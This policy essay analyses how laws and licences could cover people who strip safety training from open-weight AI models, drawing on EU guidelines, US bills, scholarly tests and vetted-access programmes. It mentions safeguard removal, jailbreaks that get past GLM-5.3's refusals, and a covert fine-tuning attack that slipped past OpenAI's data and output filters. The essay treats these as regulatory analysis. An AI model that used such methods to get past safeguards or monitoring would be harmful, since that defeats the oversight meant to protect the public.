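Safety research depends on models with their safeguards removed. Wallace and colleagues had to make one from gpt-oss to find out how dangerous it could become, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats such tests as necessary before any open-weight release. A law that banned all safeguard removal would ban these tests too. Chan and colleagues add that cheap fine-tuning lets academics and independent researchers study models they could never afford to train.

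OpenAI never published the weights of its safety-removed model. A hospital or security team could likewise make a model that refuses less and keep it in-house, so many of these uses require permission to make or hold such a model, but not to publish it. Independent researchers who lack the equipment to alter a very large model are an exception, because they may need a copy that someone else has shared.

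## Tests for deciding which modified models to regulate

Laws on powerful AI models mostly assign duties based on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Removing a model's safety training takes so little compute that someone who does it falls far below every threshold in these laws. Scholars have proposed tests based on risk instead, which would cover deliberate removal of safety training but are harder to apply.

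### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks). The duties are heavier for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute). The Act mentions fine-tuning but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider.

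The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The approach follows EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

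Many developers don't publish their training compute. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the figure uses a fallback value:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original model has systemic risk
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, for any other general-purpose model

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed one would be stricter on people who modify large models. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

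The general wording might still cover someone who strips the safety training from a systemic-risk model, since that arguably changes the systemic risk even if it takes little compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version calls the threshold an "indicative criterion", whereas the draft made anyone above it a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it defines as using more than a third of the original compute. The Commission will probably leave modifiers below that threshold alone, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

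A hobbyist may fall outside the Act for another reason. The Act covers models that someone supplies in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for them. It might not cover a person who removes a model's safety training for fun and gives the result away, much as the gunsmith rules don't cover hobbyists.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal information requests to model providers three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, began to apply on 27 July. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the package is meant to simplify the Act and reduce overlap with other laws. The firm dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake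 for 2025.

The 10^25 threshold may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted it updated because tens of models would soon pass it, but that the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the threshold would also raise the fallback value for systemic-risk models, which is a third of the threshold.

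### A worked example

For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights (also called parameters), and D is the number of *tokens*, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is there because a computer performs roughly two operations per weight to predict each token, and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

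Take a model with 200 billion weights whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| One third of that | (1.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^19 |

Ten million tokens is about as much text as 80 novels, a generous amount for removing a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on that much text still reaches only 1/500,000 of the threshold, or about 1/280,000 under the fallback value.

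The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so the test effectively compares amounts of training data. To reach a third of the original compute, the modifier would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens. A modifier who edits the weights directly, without further training, uses almost no training compute.

The Commission defends the threshold by saying that a model modified with this much computing will probably have changed significantly. That is a good reason to cover modifiers above the threshold, but a model below it may also have changed significantly. Most of the original computing goes into teaching a model language, facts and skills, and a modifier who removes refusals leaves these largely intact.

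The threshold can also miss gains in ability. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or teaching it to use a web browser. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

A compute threshold works better for companies that retrain a model on a large scale. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites an estimate that the later stages of training may have used 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 model. A company that did that much additional training on someone else's model would add two-thirds of the original compute (40 ÷ 60) and clearly become a provider.

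### Thresholds in US bills and rules

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, came closest to putting a fine-tuning threshold into US law. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer with separate duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model just above the 10^26 minimum, that is about 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's threshold of one third.

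Below that level, the bill left the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care that modified versions did not cause catastrophic harm. This covered cheap removal of safeguards, but it put the burden on a company that cannot control a model after releasing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

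The $10 million condition would not have covered some serious attackers. The attacker OpenAI imagined in its gpt-oss experiment, with perhaps several million dollars to spend, would probably have stayed under the limit. A dollar limit also exempts more fine-tuning each year as computing gets cheaper.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, that controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, so a person who stripped the safety training from a released model and posted the result online would have needed no licence. A company that retrained a released model and kept the new weights private could have come under the rule, but only after a very large amount of further training. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would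 rescind the rule and not enforce it.

California then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and other material modifications. It defines a frontier *developer* by the computing that the person has used or intends to use, so on the most natural reading, a modifier is covered only if they supply more than 10^26 operations of their own. Someone who adds a little training to a frontier model would not be covered, even though the model's total is already above the limit. The fine-tuning clause would mainly stop an original developer from leaving out the later stages of its own training. The law's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

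New York's RAISE Act had no separate threshold for fine-tuning when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It covered some models made by *distillation*, which means training a new model to imitate a larger one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. But it put duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it close to California's SB 53, with a start date of 1 January 2027. Neither state's law would cover a hobbyist who removes a model's safety training.

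### Adding a risk assessment to the compute threshold

Law professor Hacker and operations management professor Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a risk assessment. They were responding to the Commission's draft, but their main criticism applies equally to the final version.

They considered treating every instance of fine-tuning as significant unless tests showed that the risks had not changed. This would be accurate in principle, but many small companies could not carry out the tests. Relying on compute alone would be simple, but small amounts of training can change a model's behaviour badly and unexpectedly. Their hybrid test has two steps:

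1. A modifier who uses more than a third of the original training compute becomes a provider.
2. A modifier below the threshold carries out a *consequence scan*, a structured check of what could go wrong because of the change. If the scan finds a major risk, the modifier becomes a provider anyway.

The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which companies use to rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. Under the hybrid test, fine-tuning a model on carefully chosen industrial data would generally not make a company a provider, but fine-tuning it on hate speech would. Hacker and Holweg also conclude that changing a model's weights to disable refusals typically counts as a substantial modification, however little computing it takes.

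The test may cover too much. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a model generates a false accusation of misconduct against a law professor because its fine-tuning data contained news reports of similar accusations. They would treat this fine-tuning as substantial because a scan would have found a significant risk to people's reputations. Plenty of ordinary business data contains names and allegations, so a cautious company might conclude that quite routine fine-tuning had made it a provider. Hacker and Holweg limit this problem by reserving the heaviest duties for changes that affect systemic risk.

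Hacker and Holweg's legal argument is also uncertain. The EU AI Act has explicit rules for people who substantially modify high-risk AI systems, such as some recruitment tools, but not for people who modify general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg extend the rules to these people by analogy and accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

### Asking whether someone knowingly altered the safeguards

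Williams and colleagues propose a test that deals with safety removal directly. It asks up to three questions about a modified model:

1. Do regulations already apply to the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter the model's safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly? If so, the modifier is covered.
3. If not, does the modifier have some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, the modifier is covered.

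A modifier might have such a reason if the original developer had warned against the change, or if the modified model was much better at tasks in a high-risk field. Heavy computing use could be another sign. Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a high figure, such as 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation. Ten percent of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10^24 FLOP, about 80,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning in the worked example. Such a high figure matters less here than in the EU's test, because a modifier can be covered on other grounds.

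The proposal might exempt models that the original developer has shown cannot pose an unacceptable risk, even without safeguards. That would let people experiment freely with small models, which make up a large share of the models online that have had their safeguards removed. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and rules for original developers, and would introduce the test and regulate modifiers only if serious risks remained.

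The first step of the test is to check whether the original model is regulated, so the test has the same weaknesses as the rule that decides that. The 200-billion-weight model in the worked example is above the EU's threshold but below California's. If the test relied on California's SB 53, a person could remove all of that model's safeguards and have no duties. Hacker and Holweg point out that better training methods, such as those behind DeepSeek's models, may make high compute thresholds obsolete.

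### Four cases

Suppose that four modifiers each start with a released model large enough for every law to cover its original developer, and that none spends more than a few thousand dollars on computing:

- A medical software company trains the model on textbooks and patient notes so that it can help doctors.
- A travel company tunes the model for hotel bookings and weakens its refusals without noticing.
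- A hobbyist deliberately removes the safety training and publishes the result.
- A modifier trains the model on specialist data about dangerous pathogens.

The table shows whether each test would cover the modifier.

| Test | Medical adaptation | Accidental loss of refusals | Deliberate removal | Added dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third test | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
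| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | No | No | No |
| January 2025 export rule (withdrawn) | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |
| Hacker and Holweg | Possibly | Only if the scan finds it | Yes | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues | Probably not | Not until the company finds out | Yes | Yes |

The EU's answers for deliberate removal and dangerous knowledge are "probably not" rather than "no" because the Commission could in theory rely on the general wording about systemic risk. For the hobbyist, the Commission would also have to show that the activity was commercial.

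The medical company is a borderline case under the hybrid test. A scan might find that the model could give harmful advice or reveal information about a patient, and either could count as a major risk. Under the test from Williams and colleagues, the company would be covered only if it had altered the safeguards or had reason to expect an unacceptable risk. It could have reason to expect such a risk if the training also made the model much better at dangerous biology.

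Neither scholarly test works well for the travel company. Hotel data looks harmless, so a scan of the data alone would find nothing. The company would have to test the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, which a small firm might not think to do. Under the other test, the company did not knowingly alter anything, but once it learns of the problem, it has reason to believe the model may be dangerous. A rule that depends on knowledge can discourage companies from looking for problems, so a regulator might also want to require a basic test of refusals.

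### Accuracy, measurement and evasion

The compute thresholds are the least accurate of these tests for safety removal. They correctly leave out the medical company, but only because they leave out everyone who trains on a small scale. Both scholarly tests cover the hobbyist and the pathogen case. Williams and colleagues' test is probably more accurate overall because it is less likely to cover ordinary work.

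Compute is much easier to measure than consequences. A modifier can calculate it from the amount of data, or from the number of chips used and the hours they ran, and the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A consequence scan depends on judgement, so two competent people could disagree about whether a risk is "major".

A regulator can test whether someone has altered a released model's safeguards by putting the same dangerous requests to the public original and the modified version, then comparing how often each refuses. Setting a single refusal rate for all models would be unfair because, as Sokhansanj found, unmodified models already differ widely. Someone would still have to decide how large a drop in refusals is "significant", a dispute much like the one over what makes a gun automatic.

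Dangerous knowledge added to a model is harder to measure. Williams and colleagues note that a regulator may not be able to distinguish data on biological weapons from general biology data. Testing what the modified model can do is a better guide to risk, but regulators can do it only after the modification is finished. Aviation regulators solve a similar problem by requiring prior approval. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft must first test and document their effect on the whole plane, while minor changes need much less scrutiny. Regulators can enforce this rule by grounding unapproved planes, but they have no equivalent way to stop someone from using an unapproved model on a private computer.

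Modifiers can evade every test. A modifier can stop training just below a compute threshold, or several modifiers can each do part of the work. The Commission's draft partly addressed this by also treating a modifier as a provider if the combined compute first took the model past 10^25 FLOP. Hacker and Holweg supported that rule, but the final guidelines' section on modifiers leaves it out.

The hybrid test relies on modifiers to assess their own work, so dishonest modifiers can write a reassuring scan and anonymous ones can skip it. The test from Williams and colleagues also depends on what the modifier knew. Many people who remove safety training advertise it with words such as "uncensored", which makes their knowledge easy to prove, but they could stop if the label brought legal duties. They could also train a model to refuse the regulator's standard test questions and answer everything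 else.

Some people could avoid the question about safeguards without hiding anything. Someone who compresses and republishes another person's safety-removed model has not altered its safeguards, and such copies outnumber the originals. Someone who publishes only software that automatically removes refusals has not modified a model. A regulator could still argue that the person republishing a copy had reason to expect an unacceptable risk. To cover the software, the regulator would need a separate rule, like the one that treats a conversion part as a machine gun.

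Asking whether a modifier altered safeguards also helps little when the original model had few safeguards in the relevant field. For example, a modifier who trained GLM-5.2 to be better at hacking would have almost no safeguards to remove, so the regulator would have to show that the modifier had some other reason to expect an unacceptable risk.

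## Who would need a fine-tuning licence, and what it would require

A fine-tuning licence modelled on the gunsmith licence would cover people who remove safety training for paying clients, but not hobbyists who do it for free and publish the result. It would also be harder to enforce, because regulators cannot count copies of a file the way inspectors count guns.

### A draft licence

Requiring a licence for all fine-tuning would be unmanageable. Williams and colleagues noted that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models when they wrote, many apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets them modify OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023.

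The draft below therefore uses their test and covers only people who knowingly and significantly weaken a powerful model's safeguards. This is a much smaller group. Licensed gun dealers outnumber the Hugging Face accounts known to have published an original safety-removed model by about 44 to 1. An agency of ATF's size could handle applications from the people behind those accounts if they came forward.

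| Gun rule | Draft rule for models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for regular work done for livelihood and profit | The same test | Yes, but it leaves out unpaid work |
| Lighter licence for work on customers' guns, heavier one for making guns to sell | Lighter *service licence* if only the client receives the altered model, heavier *producer's licence* if the modifier sells or distributes it | Needs a substitute for ownership |
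| Applicant is at least 21 and may legally have guns | Applicant is an adult, proves their identity and has no conviction for serious computer crime | Yes, with new disqualifications |
| Fixed business premises | None | No counterpart |
| Record of each gun received and returned | Record of the original model, the change, the date and the recipient | For clients, but not for public downloads |
| Background check on most buyers | Identity check on every recipient | No counterpart for public downloads |
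| Report of a missing gun within 48 hours | Report of a leak within 48 hours | Only if the modifier notices |
| Serial number on every gun made | Mark naming the modifier and the original model | Needs a substitute, and the available ones are weak |
| Inspection of records and stock | Inspection of records and a test of the model's refusals | Needs a substitute for counting stock |
| Revocation for wilful violations | The same | Yes, with less effect |

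Ownership is a poor test for models because a contractor who returns a client's altered model can keep an identical copy. The draft's test is instead who receives the altered model. A service licence would also have to require the contractor to delete its own copy, but an inspector could not verify the deletion.

Records work well for tracing a modified model back to its source. EU food law requires each business to know who supplied a product and whom it supplied. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, under which modifiers would record which model they started from and what they changed, so that a regulator could trace a model back after a serious incident. A contractor could also record the client's name. But someone who posts a model publicly doesn't know who downloads it, and a duty to check every recipient would amount to a ban on open publication.

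An ATF inspector can find missing guns by comparing a shop's stock with its records. The same check at a modifier's office would not reveal stolen weights, because a thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place. The modifier may also never know of the theft, and so never report it. The inspector could still test the model with dangerous requests and check whether it behaves as the records describe.

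Revoking a licence would hurt a business that needs clients and a bank account, but it would not take away the modifier's weights or software, or withdraw any model they had already published.

### Six people and the profit test

Suppose six people each knowingly remove most of a powerful model's safeguards. Five start with a released model, and the sixth pays the developer of a closed model to fine-tune it on the developer's servers.

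| Person | Licence needed under the draft | Covered by the test from Williams and colleagues? | Who can easily get the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist who keeps the model | None | Yes | The hobbyist |
| A hobbyist who publishes it free | None | Yes | Anyone |
| A contractor who alters a client's model for a fee | Service | Yes | The client |
| A company that sells safety-removed models | Producer's | Yes | Paying customers |
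| A university researcher who studies the model | None | Yes | The research group |
| A customer of a paid fine-tuning service | Probably none | Yes | The customer, through the developer's servers |

The draft's worst failure is that it misses people who publish altered models for free. A company that sells altered models loses income when copies circulate, so it has a reason to limit them. A person who gives a model away has no such reason, and every download can become the source of more copies. Most free publishers would also fail the test of regular work, since they have published only one such model.

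A model altered for pay can then be widely distributed for free. The person paid to alter the Mistral model might need a licence under the draft if they did such work regularly, but the people who republished the altered model would not, unless they made a business of republishing models.

The obvious fix is to require a producer's licence from anyone who makes a covered model available to the public, paid or not. The National Firearms Act offers a precedent, since it counts loans and gifts of weapons as transfers. This rule would also cover a client who publishes a model that a contractor altered, and an academic who posts altered weights alongside a paper. An exemption for sharing with named research institutions would help the academic, but not independent researchers.

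There is less reason to license the hobbyist who keeps the model. The main danger is that the hobbyist will use it to commit a crime, which existing law already punishes. A regulator could also detect the alteration only by searching a private computer. The university researcher also needs no licence under the draft, because research isn't a business run mainly for profit. A laboratory that regularly tests altered models for paying companies might need one.

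The customer of the fine-tuning service resembles a gun owner who pays to operate a machine shop's milling machine. ATF treats the business that controls the machine as the manufacturer, and by the same reasoning the developer would need the licence. That seems sensible, because the developer can check the training data, test the fine-tuned model and shut it off, while the customer never receives the weights. But the checks can fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, evading the data inspection and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

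### Registration and proof of acceptable risk

Williams and colleagues would require modifiers who meet their test, paid or not, to register with a public authority, stating which model they modified, what they changed and what they intend to do with it. These modifiers would also have to show either that the change does not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that they have taken effective measures against it.

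This kind of registration is more like the form that a private person files before shortening a rifle than a gunsmith's licence, because it covers a particular model and not a trade. The National Firearms Act requires people to get approval before they shorten the rifle, while the two duties would apply after someone has modified a model. However, one of the examples that Williams and colleagues list would require people to register if they plan to modify a model above a compute threshold.

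Proving acceptable risk is a much heavier duty than anything ATF asks of a gunsmith. A fine-tuner could meet it by showing that the change does not materially affect the original developer's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Drug law similarly requires the maker of a generic medicine to show that it is equivalent to the original before selling it.

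The difficulty of showing that a modified model is safe depends largely on the original developer's testing. A modifier who stripped the refusals from gpt-oss could cite OpenAI's own tests of a version with its safeguards removed. If a developer's only argument for safety was that its model refused dangerous requests, that argument would fail once the refusals were removed, and the modifier would have to build a new one, which few hobbyists could do.

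A modifier who cannot show that the risk is acceptable can try to reduce it by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment. The researcher could do this easily, and the contractor could with the client's cooperation. The company could keep the weights on its own servers and sell supervised access. The hobbyist who keeps the model would have to persuade the authority that a home computer is restricted enough.

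None of this helps someone who publishes a powerful model for free, because others could remove any new safeguards and a public download is not a restricted environment. The duty of proof would therefore effectively ban publishing safety-removed versions of the most capable models, while allowing publication of safety-removed versions of weak ones. That matches the danger better than a profit test, but a legislature that wants a ban should write one openly, so that people know what is forbidden.

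Williams and colleagues worry that small firms might leave the market or ignore the rules, and that there may be too few experts to write and review safety cases. The worry about small firms matters less if the duties reach only people who knowingly weaken safeguards. But these people have the least reason to register, and many would have to give up their anonymity to do so. Williams and colleagues also concede that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", which is a reason to begin with registration alone. Registration costs little and would let a regulator learn who is doing this work, at least among those who comply.

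### Marking a model

A serial number identifies a gun because it is unique to that gun and cut into the metal. Possessing a gun with a filed-off number is a federal crime. A model can carry several kinds of mark, but most are easier to lose, and every copy of a published file carries the same one. Even an intact mark would normally lead to the person who modified the model, not to someone who downloaded and misused it.

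The simplest mark is a published *lineage*, a statement of which model the new one came from. Hugging Face lets people name the parent model when they upload a new one. This takes a minute, but a dishonest modifier can leave the field blank or name the wrong parent.

A *signed file* is harder to fake. The modifier's software calculates a short code from the file's contents, and the modifier signs that code with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This would be useful to a bank choosing a model. But the model runs just as well without its signature, and the signature no longer matches after any change to the weights, including compressing the model to fit on a laptop.

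*Watermarks* can go in a model's output or in the model itself. Software can mark the output by slightly favouring certain words as the model writes, which leaves a statistical pattern that a detector can find. A person who runs a released model chooses the software and can leave that step out. Developers can instead train the pattern into the weights, or train the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. These marks survive copying, but further fine-tuning can weaken or erase them, including fine-tuning done to remove safety training.

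An investigator may not need a mark to identify the original model. Light fine-tuning changes most weights very little, so comparing an altered model's weights with those of the likely originals will usually reveal which one it came from, even if the modifier lied about its origin. The comparison requires a copy of the altered file, so it is no help if the model runs on a private server. It also doesn't identify who modified the model, which a licensing agency would most want to know.

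Marking is therefore useful mainly for honest businesses and their customers. A company that sells altered models could put a different watermark in each customer's copy, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the customer who leaked it. Someone who releases an altered model as a free public download can't do this.

### Vetted access as a private licence

Developers of closed models already run something like a licensing system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's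 safeguards intervened.

For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access, which cover Mythos and some less capable models:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
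| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Some of the conditions resemble a gunsmith's. Applicants must prove who they are, and organisations must supply a business registration number. An organisation that wants Red Team access faces stricter conditions than a gunsmith does. It must confirm that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices, and it must supply evidence of competence, which a gunsmith does not need. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, proof of recent work and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security.

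Gun law gives gunsmiths lighter duties when they work on customers' guns, but Anthropic is stricter about client work. It approves organisations only for work on their own systems, and they must apply again for each service they want to sell. An approved firm may run the model for a client and hand over finished work, but the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. This suggests a better condition for the draft's service licence, because a contractor who keeps control of the altered model and delivers only the results creates less risk than one who hands over the weights.

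The private system is strongest on enforcement. Anthropic requires Mythos customers to let it keep their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, except for some customers that already had an exception. ATF inspectors, by contrast, may go years without seeing a gun business's records. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

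That discretion is also the system's main weakness. ATF must license an applicant who meets the conditions, and a gunsmith who loses a licence can go to court. Anthropic tells unsuccessful applicants that they can reapply after seven days. A security firm that competes with Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, might reasonably want someone other than Anthropic to hear an appeal. The government is involved only at the top tier, Specialized access, where Anthropic reviews every application with US officials.

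Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, describes two levels of OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, and Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as simulating attacks. OpenAI judges applicants on their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals must be at least 18.

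In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved Red customers, who need OpenAI's separate approval to use it. OpenAI trains its Cyber models to be better at security work as well as to refuse less of it, whereas Mythos is simply a general model with fewer safeguards. According to Shao, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

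OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology. Its contract limits customers to the research described in their approved application, and they can be in material breach if that application is no longer accurate. OpenAI's special access programme for life-science institutions allows more detailed answers on sensitive subjects but still blocks those associated with weapons. Google's Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards.

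Vetted access gives security teams and biologists an alternative to models with their safeguards removed, which weakens one argument for letting people publish such models freely. But vetted access works only while the developer keeps the weights private. An applicant whom Anthropic and OpenAI both turn down can still download GLM-5.2, which has few safeguards against being used for hacking.

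## The case for licensing fine-tuners and where the comparison fails

A licence for people who remove models' safety training would be justified if four claims were true:

1. Removing the safety training from a capable model materially raises the risk of serious harm.
2. The people who do it are identifiable, and others depend on their work.
3. A licence would change what these people do, or make them traceable.
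4. The cost to legitimate modifiers is proportionate.

Gunsmiths are easy to identify and supervise because they have premises, customers and a limited number of guns in the workshop, while people who alter models are harder to supervise. There is fairly good evidence that altering some models adds risk, but a licence would probably change little, because one publisher who ignores the law can supply everyone who wants an altered model.

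### How much risk removal adds

An altered model adds risk only if it makes some harm easier to cause than it would be with a closed model, an unaltered released model or published information. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about hacking.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as blaming hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. Security testers originally used this software for authorised simulated attacks. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

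The NCSC says the software works faster than human attackers, searches exhaustively and costs little to run at scale. But it found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is evidence that cheap open models help attackers, whether or not anyone has removed their safety training.

The best released models are capable enough to matter. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on a cybersecurity index run by the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in one test the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled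 tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model.

An attacker who wants to use GLM-5.3 for hacking gains little by removing its safety training. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, in separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its restrictions. If the two sets of tests are comparable, removal raised compliance by at most 36 percentage points. The practical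 gain is probably smaller, since an attacker would choose whichever technique worked best.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both medical and weapons uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive biology questions, so the result depends partly on what the testers ask.

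Removing safeguards therefore adds the most risk when they were strong. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that developers should have to make released models safe even though other people can undo the work. If Congress required this, the people who remove safeguards would matter much more than they do now, so a duty on modifiers makes more sense alongside a duty on developers than by itself.

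For attackers, a closed model is a poor substitute for an altered released model. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) expects attackers not to rely heavily on closed models, because the companies that run them have teams that monitor and block misuse. Saxe adds that removing a released model's safety training and adding specialised training can make it more useful to attackers than a closed model.

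However, the monitoring is imperfect. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a September revelation that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. Still, Anthropic can close an account when it discovers misuse.

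In biology, the harder question is how much a model adds to published information. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked it how to make poliovirus. It answered. The test shows that the model would answer such a request, but not that the answer was correct or included anything a library doesn't have. A model would add more if it could work out why an experiment had failed, since a beginner can't easily get that from a paper. In 2025, OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at this, but that may not be true of newer models.

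There is little public evidence of serious harm so far. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Zhipu released its weights. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. By the end of the month he was less confident. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

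Disclosed flaws are weak evidence of attacks, because a flaw can be disclosed without being exploited and defenders may have found many of these flaws with AI. The lack of attributed attacks is also weak reassurance, because a victim usually cannot tell which model an attacker used.

Saxe is fairly optimistic about the longer run, because defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power, and because several years of AI tools for deceiving people have not transformed crime. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable. His view fits the autumn's attacks better, though both could turn out to be right.

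Removing safeguards probably raises the risk of serious harm when the model is close to the frontier and its safeguards work. For hacking with the current Chinese models, removing them mainly saves an attacker some effort.

### Who the modifiers are and who depends on them

The closest thing to a gunsmith's shop is a business that sells altered models. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes Abliteration.ai, which launched a subscription service in September. It offers open-weight models with their safeguards permanently removed, for uses that include security testing and generating artificial training data. A business like this has to take payments and let customers find it, so a regulator could find it too. Like a gunsmith's customers, its subscribers pay someone else to do the work.

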